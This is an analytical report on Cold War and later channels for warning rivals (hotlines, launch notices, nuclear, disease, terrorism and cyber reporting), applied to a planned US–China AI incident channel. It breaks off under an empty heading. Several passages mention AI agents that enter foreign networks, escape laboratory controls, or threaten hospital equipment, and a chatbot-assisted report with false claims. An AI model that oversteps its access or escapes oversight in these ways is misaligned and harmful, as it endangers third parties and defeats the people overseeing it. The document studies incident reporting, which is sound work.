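The agreement on incidents at sea dealt with much more frequent events. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shouldered each other aside, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Soviets had to give up their demand for fixed minimum distances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the agreement contains general rules of conduct instead.

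As FAS describes the terms, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its country's embassy in the other's capital. Here the recipient trusts a message because an accredited officer delivers it. The navies also meet every year to review the incidents.

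*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the meetings survived the invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it could let the Soviets claim the agreement had lapsed. The Americans went but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

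John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". He had an interest in praising his own navy's agreement, but he also said that Soviet complaints had led his pilots to change how they approached Soviet bombers. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reported another meeting on 25 May 2021, after the pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting.

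### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Leaders can't write to each other about every routine event. In 1983 a working group started by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch day and night for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident. That autumn the Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and a Soviet colonel decided not to raise the alarm.

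The senators' group also wanted the centres to handle nuclear terrorism and to discuss nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the agreement of 15 September 1987 gave them the narrower job of sending the notices that other agreements require. The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the defence ministry.

Each treaty defines which events require a notice, such as moving a missile from one base to another, and what the notice must contain. Duty staff can therefore send one without asking a minister. The messages travel over a dedicated secure link, so the recipient can be confident they are genuine. Operators test the link every two hours by contacting each other.

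The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart in the first year. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, later produced most of the traffic. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report 12,892 notices under that treaty between 2017 and 2022, or about six a day.

Staff can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and that it was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that nobody can prove that the centres have prevented a war. Gottemoeller was also the chief American negotiator of New START, so she is not a neutral judge of a system that served the treaty. But the 2001 message reached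 the right people in an organisation used to reading American notices.

The centres kept working after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The centres have therefore lost their main source of traffic with Russia, though notices of missile launches continue.

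### Notices of missile launches

The 1971 agreement required notice only if a missile would leave the launching country's territory in the other's direction, as the U.S. State Department explains. An agreement signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, however, covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The launching side gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area at least 24 hours ahead. The risk reduction centres send and authenticate these notices. The notices are not listed separately in the American figures, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in March 2026 that the agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026).

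Each side can watch the other's launches by satellite and radar, so it would soon discover a false launch notice. Most AI warnings would lack this kind of check.

A notification system works only if its messages reach the people who need them. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Norway, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile. The Norwegians had notified the Russian foreign ministry beforehand through an established procedure, but for reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry or the radar crews. Russian forces went on alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike.

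Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) put Yeltsin within eight minutes of a counterattack, a stronger claim than Gottemoeller and Zhukov make. They think a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. This seems likely, since the centre was part of the defence ministry, but nobody can test it. The Norwegians could at least have discovered that their notice hadn't reached the radar command if the procedure had required the command to acknowledge it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email also reached a government without reaching anyone who could act on it.

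China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia but not with the United States. Before it tested a submarine-launched missile in the South Pacific in July 2026, it gave Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea only several hours' notice. The next month, a group of more than 40 countries led by the United States called for at least 24 hours' notice, and China rejected the call, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry also criticised the call, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), although Russia already gives the United States that much notice. Both governments seem more willing to give notice under a reciprocal agreement than in response to a public demand from an American-led group.

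### Watching for computer faults together

In the late 1990s, engineers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000. Experts worried that a failing sensor or computer might falsely report an attack, leaving leaders only 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Few thought that the date problem could launch a missile.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to open a permanent early-warning centre in Moscow. It could not be ready in time, so the two governments planned a temporary one in Colorado, according to Scoblic's *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia*. Russia pulled out in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It returned after considerable American prodding, and the defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort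 Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000) notes that Russia had by then dropped an earlier proposal to host American officers in Moscow as well.

From 30 December, three American and three Russian officers worked each shift together, with two translators. American sensors supplied the data. If a missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres was launched, the crew could give Moscow seven facts over a dedicated telephone line, including the launch time, direction and expected point of impact. Russia declined to contribute electronic data, though its officers in Moscow could describe what they saw by telephone. Some analysts suspected that Russia wanted to hide how far its warning system had decayed.

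No event met the centre's criteria. The crews saw Russian forces fire three Scud missiles into Chechnya, but the missiles' range was too short to count. Officials said at a briefing on 1 January that the centre and the repaired hotlines had worked normally (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000).

But the United States did have one serious computer fault, which left a ground station unable to process data from reconnaissance satellites for two to three hours. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, disclosed this at the same briefing but would not say where the station was or what kind of information it handled. He stressed that the fault had not affected the early-warning satellites. It therefore fell outside what the two countries had agreed to watch for. A joint centre for AI incidents would face the same difficulty, since each government would exclude its most secret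 systems, including some whose failure could worry the other.

In June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement for the permanent centre in Moscow. The two countries were to give each other a nearly continuous flow of data from their warning sensors, according to FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* (2000). The centre never opened. Unlike the temporary centre, it had no fixed deadline, and disputes over taxes and legal liability held up the building work. Relations later worsened over American missile defence.

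### Extending the link to cyberattacks

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the role of the risk reduction centres to cyber incidents. If Americans saw a damaging intrusion that seemed to come from Russia, the US centre could ask Moscow about it, and the Russian centre could likewise ask Washington. The existing duty staff would send the message over the existing secure link. The presidents also set up a separate telephone line between senior security officials.

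The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. The Obama administration sent a message through the centres warning Russia about its interference in the election, which included stealing and leaking Democratic Party emails. American newspapers reported that Russia's reply was noncommittal.

The 2016 message arrived, but the channel could not serve the purpose the presidents had intended, which was to clear up doubts about who was behind an intrusion. The American government already blamed Russia, and Russia had no reason to confirm the charge. The United States wanted to deter Russia, and it mattered little whether Russia believed the explanation. The alert message of 2001, by contrast, had offered reassurance, which suited both sides.

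Cyber notices have remained rare. The American centre handled only 26 between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 member states include both countries. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that members first used that wider system to report the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached American government networks through a software update. A missile launch is a clear event with a known owner, but defenders may take months to discover a cyberattack or work out who was responsible. Many AI incidents would be just as hard to attribute.

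### American calls that China did not take

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China as early as 1971, but the two countries did not open one between their leaders until 1998. A link between their defence ministries followed in 2008. In two crises, Chinese officials did not take American calls.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on the island, and China held the crew of 24 for 11 days. American diplomats and officers called their Chinese contacts for the first few hours but got no answer.

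On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon said that it immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers and that China declined. China's defence ministry later said that the shootdown had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks.

The silences probably had different causes. In 2001 officials may not have known what to say until their leaders had decided, while the refusal in 2023 was deliberate. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the Chinese government is not used to routine messages that senior officials do not constantly supervise. Chinese analysts have also long argued that crisis lines make American surveillance near China safer and so encourage more of the behaviour that causes crises.

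China does send routine notices when it has agreed to them. It exchanges launch notices with Russia, and it shares military data about border regions with Russia and three Central Asian states under agreements from 1996 and 1997. This record gives little reason to think that Beijing would refuse all warnings about AI, but it suggests that an unscheduled call from Washington would be a poor way to send one. That matters for the US–China AI incident line that American officials announced plans for in September 2026, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

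### Why rivals use some lines and not others

| Arrangement | Defined trigger | Routine traffic | Permanent staff | What the sender gains by being believed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line, 1963 | Only "emergency" | Tests | Yes | Varies: some messages reassure, others threaten | 11 known Cold War episodes |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yearly reviews | Naval attachés | Fewer collisions | Regular reviews, including in 2021 |
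| Risk reduction centres and launch notices | Yes | About six New START notices a day in 2017–22 | Yes | The rival does not mistake a test or an alert for an attack | Continuous since 1988 |
| Cyber notices, 2013 | Partly | Very little | Yes, shared with the centres | Little, when the message is an accusation | 26 in 2017–22, counting all partners |
| US–China military calls | No | Little | Varies | Little that China also valued | No answer in 2001 or 2023 |

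Defined triggers matter because politicians don't have to decide each time whether to notify a rival. A duty officer who must report every launch does not have to judge whether helping Russia is politically acceptable at that moment. Routine messages keep the equipment working, and both sides learn what a normal message looks like, so an unusual one stands out.

However, routine traffic can't keep a line open when one government wants to close it. North and South Korea have lines for daily contact, but the North stopped answering from February 2016 until January 2018. The incentive to be believed is probably the most important of the four features. During the Syrian war, American and Russian officers used a special line up to ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports cited by Miller. Relations were poor, but both countries had pilots in the same airspace and neither wanted a collision.

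These are only a handful of cases, mostly between the same two countries, and AI differs from missiles in ways that weaken the comparison. A rival can't watch a failed test inside a laboratory, so it may suspect that a warning is incomplete or false. If an AI agent had entered the rival's own networks, it could check the warning more easily by comparing the details with its own records. The government sending the warning would also learn about most AI incidents from a company, perhaps weeks later, whereas a duty officer learns about a missile test from the military that is planning it.

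Launch notices also concern planned events, while most AI incidents are unplanned. The nearest equivalent would be a notice of a planned test in which AI agents have live internet access, as in the British institute's trials of Mythos 5. Such a notice could give the dates and a contact who could stop the test, without describing the model. If an agent strayed into a network in another country, officials there would know whom to call.

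## Sharing between rivals on accidents, disease, terrorism and cyberattacks

Reactor accidents, epidemics, terrorist plots and cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more than missile tests do, because the government that should warn others may not yet understand what has happened, or may be embarrassed by it. Rivals have warned one another about all four, sometimes under a treaty and sometimes only by custom.

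### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government waited almost three days to admit it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Chernobyl Secrecy Fallout* (1986). On Monday morning, monitors at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactivity on workers. Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* describes how Swedish researchers used measurements to show that it came from a reactor and not a bomb, and wind data that pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The Swedes first suspected a plant in Lithuania, which was closer than Chernobyl.

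The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met the same day. The minutes, published as the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), show that members knew the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a quick statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet reactor equipment, but Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first.

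The committee decided only to prepare a press announcement. A White House spokesman said that Moscow had apparently not told the United States about the accident through diplomatic channels (Christensen, 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*). *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that the CIA first heard of it from Sweden. Even Poland, a Soviet ally, had to discover the fallout itself, at a weather station in the lake district (Polskie Radio).

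Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification. Its 136 parties include China, Russia and the United States, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty to notify therefore depends on the accident's possible effect abroad, whatever its cause.

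The state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It then sends whatever it knows about the cause, the release and the weather, and updates this information as the emergency develops. Every party must name a contact point available at all hours. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a state may opt out of both. The convention sets no penalty for failing to notify.

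The contact points proved useful on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. After an alert from its own seismic centre, the IAEA called Japan before Japan had called it. It reached Japan's contact point 95 minutes after the earthquake and sent its first message to member states 45 minutes later (IAEA, 2011). Japan gave its information under an article on voluntary notices. China, Russia and the United States were among the countries that offered help, and 37 states eventually supplied radiation measurements. OpenAI used no comparable contact point in the Medicare case.

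The convention failed in the autumn of 2017, when stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. According to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020), the IAEA asked 43 states about it and none reported an accident. Weather models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, based on about 1,300 measurements, also describes Mayak as a possible source and rules out a crashed satellite. Hopp and colleagues examined an air filter from Vienna and found a mixture of isotopes that matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed civilian reactor rather than material from making plutonium for weapons.

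Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, said there had been "no reportable events" at its plants and that inspectors had found no trace of an accident at Mayak (The Week's *Russia refutes report that nuclear accident caused 2017 radiation cloud* (2019)). According to ENSREG's *2017*, a web page by Europe's nuclear regulators, an international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice without agreeing on a source. The regulators asked to take measurements on site but got no positive answer. The IAEA said it could not locate the release without a report from the state responsible (Nuclear Engineering International).

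Japan could not have hidden its accident and needed help. Whoever released the ruthenium gained nothing by admitting it, since the amounts that reached Europe were small and nobody had the right to inspect the suspected plant. A state in that position could argue that the release was too small to require notification under the convention, although Russia did not argue this.

Chernobyl also shows how a state can be open about an accident and still mislead others about its cause. In August 1986 the Soviet Union gave the IAEA's members a 382-page report, which it asked them not to publish (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the Soviet delegation's account very frank. That account put most of the blame on the plant's staff, yet in July the head of the Soviet investigation had told the Politburo that the reactor's design was dangerous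 too. International experts found the Soviet explanation plausible, and revised their conclusions only in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). One design flaw was that the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core.

An AI agent that enters foreign networks resembles a radioactive release because its victims may find traces of it, though Anthropic's cases showed that they are less likely to notice an intrusion than a radiation monitor is to detect a release. A model that escapes its controls but stays inside a laboratory is more like a reactor fault without a release. No foreign instrument would detect such a fault, and the convention does not require anyone to report it.

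### Disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, give a government 48 hours to assess a report of unusual illness. If the event might amount to an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours.

Officials decide whether to notify the WHO by asking whether the event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify it if at least two of the answers are yes. For a few diseases, including smallpox and any new strain of human influenza, a single case is enough. The WHO may also follow up rumours and press reports. The government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours, and if it refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. As with nuclear accidents,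 states face no fine or other penalty for failing to report.

Governments agreed on these rules in 2005, largely because of SARS, a new pneumonia that killed 774 people. It appeared in China's Guangdong province in November 2002, when the existing regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China reported 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003, after the WHO asked about rumours. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April a Chinese military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. China then dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

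China did much better ten years later. On 31 March 2013, within days of identifying the virus, it notified the WHO of three people infected with H7N9, a bird flu that nobody had previously found in humans. It also released the virus's genetic sequence, so American scientists could start work on a vaccine strain before a sample reached them. By then China's national influenza centre was one of the WHO's collaborating laboratories and regularly exchanged data and samples with foreign colleagues, including Americans, so the scientists who made the discovery already had a route for reporting it.

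Governments still dispute how promptly China reported COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for details the next day and received them on 3 January. The WHO first gave the impression that China had reported the outbreak itself, then published a more detailed chronology that showed otherwise. China maintains that it informed the world promptly, but American officials accused it of a cover-up.

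The more serious complaint is that China withheld information after the first notice. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus before a team in Shanghai published the sequence on 11 January without official permission. The government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. By then, police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. An independent panel reported to the WHO in 2021 that the Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, and that the WHO could have declared an emergency sooner.

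The rules were the same in 2013 and 2020, so the difference probably came mainly from who controlled the information. In 2013, the influenza laboratory could recognise a new strain from a few samples and had a reporting routine. In Wuhan, news of a fast-growing outbreak in a large city had to pass through local officials who feared causing alarm.

Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron coronavirus variant. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon followed with restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry compared this to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples that predated South Africa's announcement, so the country singled out for reporting it was not necessarily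 where it began. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify such restrictions to the WHO, but the WHO cannot overrule them.

AI developers face a similar deterrent, since European officials were considering proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic within months of the companies' disclosures. If a state's laboratory reported a dangerous flaw, other governments might ban its models while competitors with the same flaw stayed silent.

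The health regulations also offer a useful way to handle precursor signals, because they require a government to report on suspicion, without waiting until many people are ill. Officials could ask whether a model's behaviour was serious, whether it was unexpected, and whether other countries were using the same model or software. They would still need an equivalent of the influenza laboratory, with staff who could recognise the behaviour and the authority to report it.

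### Terrorism

American intelligence agencies have a "duty to warn" people whose lives are in danger, including foreigners. The principle is at least several decades old but became a formal directive only in July 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*, applies when an agency has "credible and specific information" about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency may warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, which means a rival government when the target is a crowd in Moscow or Tehran.

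An employee who finds such information must report it immediately. One senior officer checks that it is specific enough for a meaningful warning, and another decides whether there is reason to waive the duty to warn. The agency may stay silent if, for example, the victim already knows or a warning would put American sources at undue risk. It may also stay silent to protect the sources of a foreign government that supplied the information. Otherwise, it should resolve doubts in favour of warning.

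The agency then writes a tearline, unclassified where possible. It can deliver the tearline in person or by another verifiable means, or anonymously if nothing else would protect its operations. If the information came from another American agency, that agency normally makes the decision. When there is no time to consult, an officer can warn first and inform the others within five days.

Outsiders can hardly check whether agencies follow these duty-to-warn rules, and the rules give victims no right to sue. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* reported that four agencies would neither confirm nor deny having records about a duty to warn him.

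Russia has also warned the United States. In March 2011 its security service, the FSB, told the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a man of Chechen background living near Boston, had become a follower of radical Islam and was preparing to join armed groups in Russia. The message gave wrong dates of birth for him and described no plot against Americans. FBI agents interviewed him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the case in June. They asked the FSB for more information but got no answer. The FSB sent a similar message to the CIA that September, which led to Tsarnaev's name being added to a watchlist.

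He spent the first half of 2012 in Russia without prompting a new investigation. In April 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Russia waited until after the attack to disclose an intercepted phone call in which he had discussed jihad with his mother. The FBI had acted on the tip, but Russia had held back the evidence most likely to make the FBI investigate further.

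The best-known success came in December 2017, when the CIA told Russia about a group planning attacks in St Petersburg, including one on the Kazan Cathedral. The FSB arrested seven suspects, and Vladimir Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him. Neither government has published the message, but it was evidently specific enough for the police to find the suspects. In December 2019 Putin thanked Trump again, for information about attacks planned in the city over the New Year holidays.

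Two warnings in 2024 did not prevent attacks. On 3 January bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran, at a ceremony for the general Qassem Soleimani, whom the United States had killed four years earlier. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had privately warned Iran that the Islamic State was planning an attack. They said the warning was early enough and specific enough about the location to be useful. This account comes from the side that gave the warning, and it is unclear what Iran did with the information.

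In early March the United States privately told Russia about a plot in Moscow. According to the *Washington Post*, it named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside the city, as a possible target. On 7 March the US embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for the next 48 hours. On 19 March Putin called the public warnings blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall. Russian security chiefs said the American information had been too general to identify the attackers.

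Both accounts could be true, because a warning can name the target without identifying the attackers. The *New York Times* reported that the Americans had limited what they shared because they feared exposing their sources, and that Russia had briefly strengthened security. The 48 hours passed without an attack, which may have made the warning look false. Relations had also worsened greatly since 2017 because of the war in Ukraine, and Putin had reason to suspect that the Americans were trying to frighten Russians before his re-election in mid-March.

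Intelligence about a dangerous model in a rival's laboratory would pose much the same problem. A vague warning might protect the source but give engineers nothing to fix, and one with a date would lose credibility once the date passed. The American directive would also cover few AI incidents. An agent about to disable a hospital's ventilators might count as an impending threat of serious injury, but a worrying test result or a break-in that put only data at risk would not.

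### Cyberattacks

No worldwide treaty obliges a state to warn another about a cyberattack. Much of the daily exchange of information is between computer emergency response teams, groups of engineers who help organisations deal with intrusions. The first began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers. Most countries now have a national team. If the Japanese team finds that computers in China are spreading malicious software, it can send the Chinese team the computers' network addresses and ask it to have the software removed. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams signed an agreement on such cooperation in 2011.

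These messages can stay technical, since an engineer can report an infected machine without saying who infected it, whereas the American message to Russia in October 2016 was an accusation. Response teams also label what they send using the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red restricts a message to its named recipients and green allows sharing within a wider community. Many of the teams know each other through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association.

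Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, recommend adapting this kind of cooperation to the hostile use of AI, with more involvement by public authorities. They describe how diplomats later adopted some of the engineers' habits, such as naming points of contact. They add that cooperation is still weakened because organisations report too few of their breaches and governments are often secretive about their own activities.

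Political disputes can interrupt even technical contact. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. China has made it riskier to share information about software flaws. Since September 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and foreign researchers believe the country's main intelligence service gets access to those reports.

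On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that programs worldwide use to record their activity. The engineer was following the profession's custom of telling the people who can repair the software. The warning allowed Apache, an American non-profit organisation, to issue a repair in December, which companies and governments in many countries hurried to install. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

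The main political agreement between the United States and China on hacking dates from September 2015. American officials had recently discovered that hackers, whom they believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office. The United States was also preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. When Xi Jinping visited that month, he and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, which would include the theft of the personnel records.

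The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for requests that had stalled. Ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016, and by the last meeting they said the hotline was operating. Neither side has published how often anyone used it, so it is hard to credit the hotline with any result.

Hacking did fall for a time. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by groups based in China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

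The improvement lasted two or three years at most. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said Chinese hacking had dropped dramatically after the agreement but now went well beyond its terms. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London. China denied the accusations. The promise probably helped while Beijing expected sanctions for breaking it, but the growing trade dispute weakened that incentive because American tariffs were coming anyway.

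Most of the publicly known AI incidents of 2026 were computer intrusions, so response teams could have handled warnings about them with little change to their routines. The main addition would be a contact at the developer who could stop the agent.

### How the four fields compare with AI

| Field | Who is harmed | Can outsiders detect the event? | Does a warning reveal secrets? | What happens to a state that stays silent | Where AI incidents are similar |
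|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | People near the plant, then neighbouring countries | Usually, if radiation crosses a border; finding the exact source is harder | Few, though the cause may expose design faults | Criticism and lost trust, but no penalty; Russia paid little in 2017 | An agent enters foreign networks and leaves traces there |
| Disease | The reporting country first, then potentially everyone | Often only after travellers have spread it | Few, but it may expose official failures | Criticism and demands for an inquiry; the country that reports may face travel bans | The same flaw affects models or software in many countries |
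| Terrorism | Usually the state receiving the warning | Seldom, except through espionage | Often, because it may expose an informant or an interception | Usually nothing, since few people know that it had a warning to give | An agency learns of a dangerous model inside a rival's laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | The owners of the affected systems and their customers | Often, but sometimes months later and without a clear culprit | Sometimes, including flaws that the recipient could exploit | Rarely anything, unless others blame it for the attack and impose sanctions | An AI agent breaks in by the same methods as a human hacker |

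## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. As of early December, there is no public evidence that it is operating. Neither government has named an office to answer messages, defined which incidents call for one, or reported that anyone has sent one.

### From Geneva to Washington

Official talks on AI go back to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the White House and the State Department led the American team, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests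 that Beijing wanted to steady the wider relationship, much as climate talks had done, while Washington wanted to manage specific security risks.

The Geneva talks never had a second round, although Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that China's account of its August 2024 talks with the US national security adviser indicated there would be one. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society blames the lapse on both sides' use of general diplomats instead of institutions that understood frontier models and had authority over them.

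Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement at the time.

American officials announced plans for the incident line in September, before the leaders met in Washington, according to Kelly and colleagues. From 20 to 23 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York and Washington. China's commerce ministry said that they set up the AI dialogue as part of these talks and held its first session there, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

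A recent scare may have added urgency to the talks. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during that spring's conflict with Iran. The analyst's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter. Because the talks began two days after the CNN story, Huxiu suggests that the story led to the agreement. Neither government has made that connection, and the timing is weak evidence because two days is very little time to prepare such a proposal.

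### Two texts, two names for the technology

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match almost word for word, which suggests that negotiators agreed the wording in advance. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November ("by November" in the American version) and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

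The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese wrote "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He said Xi liked the new term too. China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own.

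Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a future AI far more capable than people, but the American government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The difference matters little in a communiqué but could matter in an emergency. An American duty officer who used the researchers' definition might not warn Beijing about a misbehaving AI customer-service agent, even though Beijing expected a warning. The two governments could avoid this by listing the kinds of system they mean.

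They also left out almost everything an operator would need. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### What happened in November

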